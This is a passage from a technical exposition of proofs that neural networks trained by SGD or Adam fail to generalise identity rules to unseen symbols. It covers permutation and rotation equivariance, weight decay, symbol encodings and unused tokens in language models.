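The proof requires a permutation that turns x₁ into x₂ and leaves every training string unchanged. It is easy to build because each slot has its own coordinates, so each slot can have its own swap. Suppose the symbols C, D, E and F are unseen. Swapping C with E in slot 1, D with E in slot 2 and C with F in slot 3 turns CDC into EEF. This changes the pattern from αβα to ααβ without moving any coordinate of a seen symbol. Any pattern of unseen symbols can be turned into any other in the same way.

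Boix-Adserà and colleagues then compare the original MLP in two ways with a second MLP that applies this permutation to its inputs. If both start from the same weights, their weights stay equal throughout training, because the permutation doesn't alter any training string. If the second MLP starts instead with its first-layer columns rearranged to cancel the permutation, the two compute the same function throughout training. Together, the comparisons show that permuting the first-layer columns of the trained network leaves the distribution of its weights unchanged. The outputs for x₁ and x₂ therefore have the same distribution, which is a stronger result than the equal averages in the lemma.

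The main result, Theorem I.2, has three assumptions:

- every template consists only of wildcards;
- the labels of the templates are not all the same;
- there are at least k unseen symbols.

Under these assumptions, for every training step t there is a string x of unseen symbols that matches some template z of the task and has

E[(f(x; θₜ) − f\*(z))²] ≥ c > 0

The constant c depends on the templates and their labels, but not on t. Since SGD uses a new example at each step, c also does not depend on the amount of training data.

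Without the assumption about wildcards, an MLP might determine the label from a familiar symbol. If the templates are Aα with label +1 and Bα with label −1, it only has to learn which label goes with A and which with B in slot 1, and both symbols occur in training. If all labels were the same, a constant output would solve the task. The number of unseen symbols matters because a template of length k can contain up to k different wildcards, and each needs its own symbol. In the same-different task k is 2, so C and D are enough. With C alone, there would be no pair of different unseen symbols to test.

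The theorem also assumes one-hot codes with separate weights for each slot. If a shared embedding turns each symbol into a vector before the MLP receives it, symbols can't be swapped one slot at a time in the same way.

### How large the error must be

The constant c comes from a short calculation. Choose two templates with different labels y and y′, and let x and x′ be strings of unseen symbols that match them. By the lemma, the outputs for x and x′ have the same average, a. The expected squared error on x is the variance of the output plus the squared distance from its average to the label:

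E[(f(x) − y)²] = Var f(x) + (a − y)² ≥ (a − y)²

The error on x′ is likewise at least (a − y′)². A single number a cannot be close to both labels. Its distance from the farther one is at least half the gap between them, so the larger of the two errors is at least

¼(y − y′)²

For the labels +1 and −1, this lower bound is ¼ · 2² = 1. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of exactly 1 on both strings, so training cannot reduce the larger of the two errors below what a constant output achieves. For the labels 1 and 0, the lower bound is ¼, which a constant output of ½ achieves.

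With labels +1 and −1, one can also work out the average of the two errors. Write f for the output on either string, since both have the same distribution:

½E[(f − 1)²] + ½E[(f + 1)²] = 1 + E[f²]

Any output other than 0 therefore raises the average error. In the pair of runs imagined above, the mean error is 0.965 on CC and 1.165 on CD, which average to 1.065.

The lower bound on error applies to whichever of the two strings the network does worse on, and the network may do well on the other. A network that answered −1 to every unseen pair would have an error of 0 on CD and 4 on CC.

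The equality of distributions also shows that failures are common. The expected error of 1 does not show this by itself, because a network that was nearly always right but occasionally wrong by an enormous amount could have the same expected error. A network generalises on unseen symbols with error (ε, δ) if its squared error on each matching string is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When ε is below 1, the acceptable outputs for CC, close to +1, do not overlap with those for CD, close to −1. The two outputs have the same distribution, so to meet the definition, that distribution must place a probability of at least 1 − δ in each range. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so 2(1 − δ) ≤ 1, and the failure rate δ is at least ½ for any MLP covered by the lemma.

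Training many MLPs and averaging their outputs does not help either. As the number of networks grows, the averages for CC and CD approach the same number a.

### Depth, width, training time and optimiser

The proof of equivariance uses the form g(Wx; ψ) but doesn't depend on what is inside g. It therefore still holds with more layers, wider layers or a different nonlinear function, since these change only g and ψ. Even a quite different kind of network could follow the first layer, as long as the input passes through W first. Networks with connections that carry the input past the first layer don't have this form, but Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that training them still treats permutations symmetrically.

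Longer training fails for a similar reason, since the induction covers every training step. Before training, the outputs for CC and CD have the same distribution because the columns of W are all drawn from the same distribution. Updates on words made of A and B then affect w₇ and w₈ in the same way. A falling training loss shows only that the network is fitting the pairs of A and B.

The proof also covers both rich training, in which the hidden features change substantially, and lazy training, in which they hardly change. In lazy training, the network behaves much like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Many proofs about neural networks hold only for lazy training, where the mathematics is simpler. The induction above follows the exact updates, so it holds however far the features move.

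In the lazy case one can check the result independently. With n training strings, a kernel method predicts

f̂(x) = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

where y lists the n training labels, the matrix K holds the similarities between training strings, λ is the strength of the penalty on complex solutions, and k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training string. Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out that for an MLP with one-hot inputs, the similarity of two strings depends only on the number of slots in which they agree. CC agrees with AA, AB, BA and BB in no slot, and neither does CD. The lists k(CC) and k(CD) are therefore identical, and so are the predictions. Here the failure is the same in every run and doesn't depend on chance.

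The proof extends to minibatches if the original and shuffled runs use the same batches. The gradient on a batch is an average of terms δxᵀ in the original run and δxᵀPᵀ in the shuffled run, so the two gradients still differ only in the order of their columns. Brugiapaglia and colleagues require that the choice of batches not depend on the current weights, which is true of ordinary random sampling. Their version also allows any differentiable loss and a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

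Adam preserves the match too, because it updates each weight separately. If the first-layer gradients in the shuffled run are those of the original run with the columns rearranged, then both of Adam's running averages, which start at 0, are rearranged in the same way, and so is the ratio that sets each step. The corrections for the early steps depend only on the step number t, and ε is a constant, so both are the same for every column. The first-layer matrix is therefore WPᵀ after each Adam step, as it was for SGD. Brugiapaglia and colleagues wrote this out for a simplified Adam that uses all the data at every step, and noted that it extends to batches. The two optimisers differ for transformations that mix coordinates, but the four-symbol example only needs to reorder them.

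The argument also holds for most other common training methods. Li and colleagues list momentum, batch normalisation and changing learning rates among the features their proof allows, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues include gradient flow, which is SGD idealised to infinitely small steps. L-BFGS, the method in Tupper and Shahriari's experiments, combines past gradients and steps through sums, multiples and inner products. None of these operations depends on the order in which the weights are listed, so the argument covers L-BFGS too.

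Weight decay makes the failure more consistent. It shrinks w₃, w₇ and w₈ towards 0 in every run. Once they are negligible, CC and CD both produce a first-layer total of about b, so the network gives them nearly the same answer. Without decay, it would give them two random answers.

The proof requires the starting weights to be symmetric, but they need not be fully independent. Brugiapaglia and colleagues require only that the particular permutation being used leave the distribution of W₀ unchanged. In the four-symbol example, slot 1 could start with larger weights than slot 2 and the proof would still work, because w₇ and w₈ would remain interchangeable. The proof would fail if the network started from the hand-picked weights that solve the task for the whole alphabet. Those weights tie "C in slot 1" to "C in slot 2", so swapping C and D in slot 2 alone would break the match. Abbe and Boix-Adserà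 likewise note about their own results that a network that already computes the right function at the start has nothing to learn. They also cite earlier work in which a specially designed network, trained by SGD, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The limits they prove apply to networks with regular structure and random starting weights.

### Earlier uses of the same symmetry

For almost two decades before Boix-Adserà and colleagues applied equivariance of training to unseen symbols, researchers had used it mainly to study how many examples a network needs. In 2004 Andrew Ng observed that if a learner is equivariant under a group of transformations and can learn a task, it can also learn every transformed version of that task. A learner with many symmetries can therefore learn many tasks, and it may need many examples to distinguish among them. Ng used this to construct tasks with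 d input coordinates on which such learners need a number of examples proportional to d, while a method suited to the task needs far fewer.

Li and colleagues begin with an example close to the unseen-symbol problem. Each input has a single non-zero coordinate out of d, equal to +1 or −1, and its sign is the label, a rule that is trivial for a person. An MLP trained by SGD from Gaussian starting weights is equivariant under rotations. The prediction of any such learner can depend only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. If the training set has fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of all new inputs have a non-zero coordinate that was 0 throughout training, so all these inner products are 0. The learner does no better than chance on those inputs, so it is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

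Li and colleagues' main theorem compares MLPs with convolutional networks on the task of deciding whether the first half of an input's coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. For Gaussian inputs with d coordinates, every rotation-equivariant learner needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a small convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d. The same task is therefore hard for all rotation-equivariant learners, whereas Ng's technique could show only that each has some hard task.

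Li and colleagues give another proof using a method they call direct coupling, which is almost the same as the argument about CC and CD. The inputs are rows of d pixels with two white pixels each, and the task is to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one pixel between them. Suppose pixels 21 and 22 are black in every training image. Swapping them leaves the training set unchanged, but it turns a test image with white pixels 20 and 21 into one with white pixels 20 and 22, which has the other label. No permutation-equivariant learner can reliably get both right. With fewer than d/10 training images, at least four fifths of the pixels are black in every image, so such swaps are easy to find. Li and colleagues proved that the learner needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter.

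Abbe and Boix-Adserà studied the amount of computation needed rather than the number of examples. They showed that gradient descent with a little noise added to each step cannot efficiently learn a function whose transformed versions are too different from one another. An example in *On the non-universality of deep learning* has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The function is 0 if the number of +1s is even, 1 if that number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and −1 if it leaves a remainder of 3. Reordering the inputs doesn't change this function, so reordering alone can't show that it is hard to learn. The proof uses sign flips instead, and the bound applies to MLPs of any depth whose starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative.

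These earlier results give lower bounds on the number of examples or the computing time needed. In the pixel task, a large enough training set will include every pixel in white, and then no swap of two pixels leaves all the training images unchanged. But the unseen symbols C and D never appear in training, so more examples made from A and B cannot break the symmetry between C and D.

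## What more data can and cannot change

The effect of more training data on an MLP with one-hot inputs depends on whether the added words contain new letters and, if they do, whether those letters appear in only one slot.

### More words and more letters

The letters A to X form 24 × 24 = 576 two-letter words, so any further data can only repeat them. Swapping Y and Z in slot 2 changes none of these words, so the network can learn no more about YY and YZ from all 576 than from a sample of 72. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained ReLU networks on such samples with SGD for 5,000 passes. The networks with two or three hidden layers fitted the training words almost perfectly, but with one-hot codes, their average scores over 40 runs did not discernibly differ between matching and mismatched words made of Y and Z.

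More training words can help with unseen combinations of familiar letters, though the gain may be small. Kopparti and Weyde varied the share of their data used for training, and with 95% of it their MLPs reached at most 68% accuracy on the rest. They used binary codes, so the symmetry proof for one-hot inputs doesn't apply to their results.

Adding words with new letters lets the network learn those words, but the letters still missing gain nothing. If an alphabet has 10,000 symbols and training covers 9,990 of them, the network is at chance on words made of the other ten. (More symbols do help some networks with a shared embedding.)

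Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a reason for this in lazy training. Write κ(j) for the similarity of two words that agree in j slots. When the alphabet is large, two training words rarely share a letter, so most similarities equal κ(0). For the templates αα and αβ, the typical similarities form the matrix

N = [ K(AA, BB), K(AA, BC) ; K(BC, AA), K(AB, CD) ] = [ κ(0), κ(0) ; κ(0), κ(0) ]

The two rows are identical, so a word's similarities to the training data do not determine its template. Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that transformers succeed requires N to be invertible, and a matrix with two identical rows is not invertible.

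The symmetry also implies a minimum amount of data, although none of these papers states it in this form. If two letters never appear in slot 2, swapping them there changes nothing in the training set. Ruling out every such swap requires at least m − 1 of the m letters to appear in slot 2. Each word fills that slot once, so the training set needs at least m − 1 words, which is 25 for the English alphabet and 49,999 for a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols. Tupper and Shahriari put the requirement more strongly in their abstract, as "virtually all possible inputs", but their theorem only shows that nearly all the letters must appear.

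A network can fail to recognize ZZ as a matching pair even when Z is the only letter missing from training. If the training words cover A to Y, there is no second unseen letter to swap with Z, so we add a 27th letter, \*, that no word uses. Its input weights never affect training, so the network learns exactly what it would have learned without them. Z and \* are now both unseen, so ZZ has the same distribution of scores as Z\*, which should count as "different".

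### Letters seen in only one slot

As Tupper and Shahriari point out, the swap requires only that Y and Z never appear in slot 2. Training can include any number of words such as YA, YB, ZA and ZB, and YY and YZ will still have the same distribution of scores. Training on these words does change the weights for "Y in slot 1". Since every training word that starts with Y has the label "different", the network will probably give both YY and YZ low scores, which is right for YZ and wrong for YY.

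The symmetry can survive even when Y and Z appear in slot 2. If AY and AZ are added to the training set, both labeled "different", the swap turns each into the other, so the set as a whole stays the same. As long as training draws AY and AZ equally often and in random order, YY and YZ again have the same distribution of scores. Marcus's derivation doesn't cover this case, because the gradients for "Y in slot 2" and "Z in slot 2" are no longer 0. Training changes both sets of weights, but nothing in the data ties "Y in slot 1" more closely to one than to the other.

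| Words added to the training set | The same words after the swap | Is the set unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| YA and ZA, "different" | YA and ZA, "different" | Yes |
| AY and AZ, "different" | AZ and AY, "different" | Yes |
| AY alone, "different" | AZ, "different" | No |
| YZ, "different" | YY, "different" | No |
| YY, "same" | YZ, "same" | No |

A word breaks the symmetry if it and its swapped version, with the same label, appear in the data at different frequencies. YZ always does so in correctly labelled data, because its swapped version is YY, which would be wrongly labelled "different". But a network trained on YZ may then rank YY above YZ only because it has memorised YZ. Including AY but not AZ also breaks the symmetry, but the network then learns to associate "Y in slot 2" with "different", which if anything lowers the score of YY.

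So breaking the symmetry removes the proof of failure without giving the network a reason to succeed. A small lazy-training example shows how badly things can go. Let the alphabet be A and B, train on AA (+1), AB (−1) and BA (−1), and test on BB. Suppose two words have similarity 4 if they agree in both slots, 2 if they agree in one and 1 if they agree in none. The kernel method then fits the training labels exactly by giving AA, AB and BA the coefficients 0.75, −0.5 and −0.5. Its score for BB is

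1 · 0.75 + 2 · (−0.5) + 2 · (−0.5) = −1.25

BB shares a slot with AB and with BA, both of them "different", and shares nothing with AA, the only example of "same". Larger alphabets have the same problem. If training includes the 675 two-letter words other than YY, YY shares a slot with 50 of them, all "different". For an alphabet of any size, the kernel formula gives the missing word a negative score. This result holds whenever a second shared slot adds more similarity than the first, as it does for nonlinear MLPs in lazy training. Rich training doesn't have to follow this formula.

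An experiment with ordinary training supports the same conclusion. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, trained MLPs with Adam to separate three-letter strings of the form ABA from other patterns, using one-hot codes and an alphabet of 12 letters. They suspected that the networks failed on unseen letters because the weights for those letters had never changed. They tested this by using all 12 letters in training and holding out only particular strings. If "ded" was in the test set, for example, "ede" was in the training or validation set. The MLPs classified every training string correctly but scored 50% on the test, which is chance. The experiment shows that training every input weight is not sufficient for an MLP to generalize the pattern. Larger training sets might have given a better result, since these were small and 12 letters allow only 132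 strings of the form ABA.

### What a single network will answer

The theorem is about averages over random starts, and people usually train and use one network. The scores of CC and CD are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them gives an equally likely outcome. From this one can work out the average accuracy, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues do not do. Let p be the probability that the network's score for CC is above the threshold for "same". The probability for CD is also p. The network is right about CC with probability p and right about CD with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy on the two words is

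½ (p + 1 − p) = ½

This holds for any threshold that does not depend on the unseen letters, and for any test set of unseen letters with as many matching as mismatched words. Weyde and Kopparti's first experiments fit the prediction closely. They trained MLPs on six letters and tested them on the other six, in four tasks with three-letter patterns. After a search over network sizes, learning rates and dropout rates, the MLPs scored 50% on all four tasks.

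An individual network can still be lucky, but luck becomes much rarer as the number of unseen letters grows. The reasoning that gave a limit of ¼ for CC and CD extends to more letters. Suppose there are u unseen symbols and the test consists of all u² words made from them. Hold everything in the network fixed except the slot-2 weights for these symbols, which are still independent random draws. For symbol i to work, its slot-2 weights must produce "same" after symbol i and "different" after every other unseen symbol. Let qᵢ be the probability that a random draw does this. No draw can do it for two different symbols, so q₁ + … + q_u is at most 1. The network passes the whole test only if all u draws work, and the probability of that is

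q₁ · q₂ · … · q_u ≤ (1/u)ᵘ

The bound is 1 in 3,125 for five symbols and 1 in 10 billion for ten. Someone who trains a single network and tests it only on Y and Z could easily get a perfect score by chance. A perfect score on ten unseen symbols would be strong evidence that one of the proof's assumptions did not hold.

### How weight decay changes the answers

Without weight decay, a network's answers on unseen words are arbitrary, but with it they converge. The speed depends on the factor 1 − ηλ by which each step shrinks w₇ and w₈, the weights for C and D in slot 2. Suppose that changing the first layer's totals by one unit changes the output by at most M. Then after t steps

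|f(CC) − f(CD)| ≤ M (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖w₇(0) − w₈(0)‖

If M stays bounded, the difference goes to 0. The slot-1 weights for C and D shrink too, so CC, CD, DC and DD all approach the output the network would give if both slots were empty. Unless that output lies right at the threshold, the network gives all four words the same answer and gets exactly half right. The average accuracy is the same as without weight decay, but individual runs no longer score above or below it by chance.

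In large language models, this shrinkage can bring weights almost to zero. Their input table has one row of weights per token (a word or piece of a word), and each row acts as the weights on a one-hot input. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, examined OLMoE-1B-7B, a transformer whose training text is public. They found 251 rows with lengths near zero, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. In 250 of these rows, the length was between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². That agrees with the training settings, under which decay alone should multiply an unused row by roughly e⁻²⁶. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use the same effect to search for tokens that a model has hardly been trained on.

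### Familiar symbols inside a template

In the templates Aα (+1) and Bα (−1), which the theorem excludes, the familiar symbol gives the label away. The first-layer total for AY is

u(A) + v(Y) + bias

where u(A) is the trained weight for A in slot 1 and v(Y) is the random starting weight for Y in slot 2. The network is right about AY if v(Y) is too small to overturn the effect of A. More data should help here. With many different symbols in place of α, the network has to give the right label despite many different values of v. Weight decay helps as well, by shrinking v(Y). One of Boix-Adserà and colleagues' examples is "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", with the label 5. An MLP could learn to answer such questions from the number alone, so getting them right with new names would not show that it had learned a relation.

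Familiar symbols do not help when they are the same in both templates, even if they make up most of the program. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use the templates "α=1; β=−1; print(α)", labelled +1, and "α=1; β=−1; print(β)", labelled −1. If C and D are unseen variable names, swapping them only inside the brackets turns one program into the other and leaves the training data unchanged. The theorem's proof therefore still applies, and the expected squared error is at least 1 on one of the two programs. The same argument applies whenever two templates with different labels have the same fixed symbols in the same slots and there are enough unseen symbols to fill the wildcards.

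### Symbols as answers

So far the network's output has been a single number. In other tasks the answer is itself a symbol. The simplest is copying, where the template α has the label α, so that A should give A and D should give D. A network for such a task usually has a separate row of output weights rᵢ for each symbol i. From the last hidden values h it computes a score sᵢ = rᵢ · h for each symbol and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ with the softmax function:

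pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₘ))

Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem for MLPs covers only numerical labels, but the same kind of swap works on the output rows. Suppose u symbols never occur as the correct answer in training. Swapping the starting rows of two of these symbols gives an equally likely training run, which ends with those two rows swapped and all other weights unchanged. For any test input, the network is therefore equally likely to choose each of the u symbols. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so if the correct answer is one of the u symbols, the network picks it in at most 1 in u runs on average.

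This result needs fewer assumptions than the one about inputs. The bound applies to any symbol that was never the answer in training, even if it appeared in the input thousands of times, under any code. Any kind of network can compute h, as long as the output rows are separate from the input weights. If a network uses the same weights for a symbol's input and output, swapping the output rows also changes the input, and the argument no longer works.

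In practice the results tend to be worse than 1 in u. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for output row i is

(pᵢ − 1) h if i is the correct answer

pᵢ h if it is not

An unused symbol's input weights receive no gradient, but its output row receives one at every step that always acts to lower the symbol's score. More training on the same answers therefore works against predicting unused symbols. Weyde and Kopparti trained three kinds of recurrent network to predict the third letter of a pattern using six letters, then tested them on six other letters. The bound allows one correct answer in six, and random guessing among all 12 letters would give 8.3%. All three scored 0%, mostly because they predicted only letters from the training set.

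The output rows of unused symbols also grow alike. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that for two such symbols i and j, one step of SGD with weight decay gives

‖rⱼ − rᵢ‖ after the step ≤ (1 − λη + ηR²p) ‖rⱼ − rᵢ‖ before it

where R is the largest possible length of h and p is the highest probability the network gives either symbol on any example in the batch. The rows move closer together when R²p < λ, which happens once the network fits the training data well. Their proof in fact supports a stronger statement when the steps are small. The gradient lowers the higher of the two scores more strongly, so it pulls the rows together even without weight decay. This may be part of the reason why Lazić and colleagues also saw the rows become similar in transformers trained with λ = 0, although they used a different optimiser and shared weights between input and output.

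The same thing seems to have happened in released models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused, and each token uses the same vector for input and output. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, Lazić and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same direction) between the vectors of unused tokens, compared with 0.09 for ordinary ones. In the largest model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. Further training can separate the unused tokens, but slowly. When they trained the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in fewer than 500 steps with letters or English adjectives as the symbols, but needed about 5,000 with the unused tokens.

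## How symbols are encoded, and where SGD and Adam differ

With one-hot codes, swapping two input coordinates turns CC into CD. If each letter is encoded as 26 arbitrary numbers, swapping two of them usually doesn't produce another letter's code, so a proof of failure needs a different transformation. SGD and Adam are equivariant under different transformations, so for some codes the proof applies to one optimizer but not the other.

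### Rotations, reflections and reorderings

The proof that training is equivariant relied on the fact that PᵀP is the identity for any permutation matrix P. Every orthogonal matrix Q has the same property. Orthogonal matrices are the rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles, and the permutations are a special case. With Q in place of P, the SGD step on the transformed data is

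WQᵀ − ηδ(Qx)ᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)Qᵀ

so the original run and the transformed run stay matched, as before.

The starting weights W₀ must also have the same distribution as W₀Qᵀ. This holds for every Q if the entries of W₀ are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and equal variance, since the probability of such a row depends only on its length. Brugiapaglia and colleagues used this to prove that SGD respects all orthogonal transformations, with or without weight decay. If the entries are instead drawn independently from a uniform distribution, only reorderings and sign changes leave their joint distribution unchanged. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between penalties on large weights, since a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged but generally changes the sum of their absolute values.

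Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a slot has two coordinates and the only letter in training is A, with the code (1, 0). The gradient for a hidden unit's two weights in that slot is a multiple of (1, 0), and Adam's first step is, say, (η, 0). If we rotate the code so that A becomes (0.8, 0.6), the gradient becomes a multiple of (0.8, 0.6), and an SGD step rotates with it. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, so it is (η, η), whereas rotating the original step would give (0.8η, 0.6η). *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also uses the first step to prove that Adam is not rotation-equivariant.

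Reordering the coordinates reorders Adam's steps in the same way, as in the four-symbol example. Reversing a coordinate's sign also reverses its step, because the gradient and its average mₜ change sign while vₜ, the average of the squared gradients, stays the same. In an appendix, Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved that training with Adam is equivariant under all signed permutations, which combine these two changes. The matrices for these permutations have a single 1 or −1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere.

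Other optimisers fall on one side or the other. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied rotations inside models that multiply two weight matrices. The test has the same form as the one needed here: when the gradient G becomes GQ, the update must also be multiplied by Q. RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor fail it, as Adam does. SGD with momentum passes, and so do Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam in which all weights share one step size. Singh also shows that an update rule based only on the current gradient passes exactly when it can be written as

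H(GGᵀ)G

where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ. A rotation doesn't change GGᵀ, because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. The proof for SGD should therefore extend to the methods that pass, provided they also train the first layer.

The choice of coordinates can strongly affect what Adam learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points whose ideal boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary and gradient descent a straight one. When they rotated the data by π/32 radians (less than 6 degrees), Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was further from the ideal than gradient descent's.

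### Which codes the proofs rule out

In an orthonormal code, each letter's vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. With 26 letters and 26 entries per vector, every orthonormal code is a rotated or reflected one-hot code, so the vector for letter i is Qeᵢ, where eᵢ is its one-hot vector. Applying Q in both slots is an orthogonal transformation of the whole input, so an MLP trained by SGD from Gaussian initial weights gives answers with the same distribution under every orthonormal code. The limits proved for one-hot inputs therefore also hold for every orthonormal code, including the limit that a network classifies both CC and CD correctly in at most a quarter of runs. D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2023), in *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning*, proved that graph neural networks trained by SGD also fail on unseen letters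 with orthonormal codes.

The argument even covers some codes in which the letters overlap. Let y and z be the vectors for the unseen letters Y and Z, and suppose they have the same length. The reflection

T = I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖², where v = y − z

swaps y and z, and leaves a vector x unchanged if x·y = x·z. If Y and Z have equal inner products with every training letter, applying T in slot 2 turns YY into YZ without altering the training data. SGD then gives both words the same distribution of scores.

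Orthonormal codes meet this condition because all the inner products are 0. So does the reverse of the one-hot code, which has a 0 in each letter's own place and a 1 in the other 25. Any two letters then share 24 active entries, yet the MLP fails on unseen letters just as it does with one-hot codes. Adam fails too, because swapping Y and Z only reorders two coordinates. This example shows that overlap with the training letters isn't enough, and that Y and Z must also overlap with them in different ways. It qualifies an old connectionist view, repeated by Brugiapaglia and colleagues, that networks generalise when the codes of new inputs overlap with those of old ones.

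For Adam, the transformation that swaps Y and Z has to be a signed permutation. A few orthonormal codes other than the one-hot code allow this. Suppose the letters have these codes:

A = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)

B = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

C = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

D = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Swapping the last two entries turns C into D and leaves A and B unchanged, so a network trained with Adam on only A and B cannot reliably distinguish CC from CD. A randomly chosen orthonormal code has no such swap, and the proof for Adam does not apply to it.

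| Code | What swaps Y and Z | SGD, Gaussian start | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | A reordering | Provable failure | Provable failure |
| One-hot with 0 and 1 exchanged | A reordering | Provable failure | Provable failure |
| Random orthonormal | A reflection | Provable failure | No proof |
| Three random active entries | Usually no orthogonal matrix that keeps the training letters fixed | No proof | No proof |

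The shorter proof by Brugiapaglia and colleagues assumes that the loss has a unique minimum. That assumption fails if the letters are linearly independent (no letter's vector is a sum of multiples of the others), Y and Z are missing from training, and the loss has no penalty on the weights. The training inputs then leave some directions uncovered, and changing the first-layer weights in those directions doesn't affect the loss. So the proof, which would otherwise rule out all such codes, doesn't apply to unseen letters encoded this way.

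### The span of the training letters

Marcus attributed the failure to input units that are always 0 during training, because their weights never change. With a random orthonormal code, almost every entry of every letter's code is non-zero, so training changes all the first-layer weights. The network still fails because these changes cancel out when the input is a new letter.

Each SGD step adds a multiple of a training input to each row of W. Write δₛ for the error signals at step s and xₛ for the training input. Without weight decay, after t steps

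W(t) = W(0) − η (δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δₜxₜᵀ)

and for a new input x

W(t)x = W(0)x − η [δ₁(x₁·x) + … + δₜ(xₜ·x)]

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, use this form of the update to show that training affects the first layer's response to x only through the inner products between x and the training inputs. In the example with two coordinates, SGD changes the weights by some multiple c of A's code, (0.8, 0.6). Let the unseen letter Y have the code (−0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to A's. The change in the response to Y is

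c (0.8 · (−0.6) + 0.6 · 0.8) = 0

Both weights have moved, but their combined effect on Y is the same as before training.

When codes overlap, training does change the network's response to a new letter. The span of the training letters is every vector that can be made by adding multiples of their codes. Any new code y is the sum of its projection, which lies inside the span, and a remainder at right angles to the span. SGD changes only how the network responds to the projection. The remainder is still multiplied by the random starting weights, perhaps shrunk by weight decay.

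Suppose all L training letters occur in both slots, and the projection of y is the mixture c₁x₁ + … + c_L x_L of their codes. Write ΔW for the change in the weights of one slot since the start of training. Then

ΔW y = c₁ ΔW x₁ + … + c_L ΔW x_L

so the learned response to Y is a mixture of the learned responses to the old letters. The coefficients are the same in slot 1 and slot 2. For YY the network therefore receives the same mixture of familiar letters twice, while for YZ it usually receives two different mixtures. That difference gives it a chance to apply what it has learned about matching letters. If Y and Z have the same projection, the difference disappears. This happens exactly when they have equal inner products with every training letter, which is the condition under which the reflection T leaves the training data unchanged.

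With random codes in d dimensions, the projection of a new letter's code onto the span of L training letters' codes holds on average L/d of its squared length, if L is at most d. This is because a random vector has on average 1/d of its squared length along each of d perpendicular directions, and the span generally has L dimensions. For 24 training letters, the average is 92% in 26 dimensions but only 2.4% in 1,000. Once L reaches d, the span generally covers the whole space. A small projection can still be enough, since the accuracy of Tong and Pehlevan's richly trained MLPs on random codes hardly depended on d.

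Whitening, a common preprocessing step that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, can remove this overlap. When the inputs have at least as many features as examples, whitening the training and test inputs together makes them all orthogonal. Wadia and colleagues proved that a network with a fully connected first layer and rotationally symmetric starting weights then cannot generalise at all under SGD. Whitening the codes of an alphabet would similarly turn overlapping, linearly independent codes that might have worked into orthonormal codes that provably fail.

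Adam's steps don't stay inside the span. In the example with two coordinates, its first step of (η, η) changes the response to Y by −0.6η + 0.8η = 0.2η. In principle, this could help the network generalize to unseen symbols. If the gradient for a hidden unit in slot 2 is the exact opposite of its gradient in slot 1, Adam's steps in the two slots are also opposite, both inside and outside the span, so their effects cancel on YY but usually not on YZ. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces enough of this effect to matter.

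### Vectors built to defeat any code

Brugiapaglia and colleagues can construct inputs on which an SGD-trained network must fail, however the letters are encoded, as long as the codes have at least 26 entries. The codes of the 24 training letters cannot span a space of that dimension, so we can choose two vectors α and β of equal length, at right angles to each other and to all 24 codes. Some orthogonal transformation swaps α and β and leaves the codes of the training letters unchanged. Applying it in slot 2 turns the input (α, α) into (α, β), so both inputs have the same distribution of scores, although only (α, α) has two identical halves.

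The vectors α and β probably don't encode any letter, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reject them as invalid inputs. This is a good objection when the question is about symbols, since nobody needs a network to compare vectors that don't represent any. The construction still shows that the network hasn't learned to compare arbitrary vectors. Its success on real letters has to come from the part of their codes that lies in the span.

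One uncovered direction is enough to cause this kind of failure. If α is at right angles to all the training codes, the reflection that turns α into −α leaves those codes unchanged, so (α, α) and (α, −α) have the same distribution of scores. This construction is impossible only when the codes of the training letters span the whole space. One-hot codes can't do that while a letter is missing, because each letter adds its own dimension. Short codes can easily span the space without every letter. For example, in the five-digit binary code for the alphabet, the letters A to X already span all five dimensions.

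Covering the space still does not guarantee success, as Kopparti and Weyde's near-chance results with short binary vectors show.

### Experiments with letters

Three experiments tested different symbol encodings on the task described earlier. Training used 24 matching and 48 mismatched words, with Y and Z held out, and scores were averaged over 40 runs.

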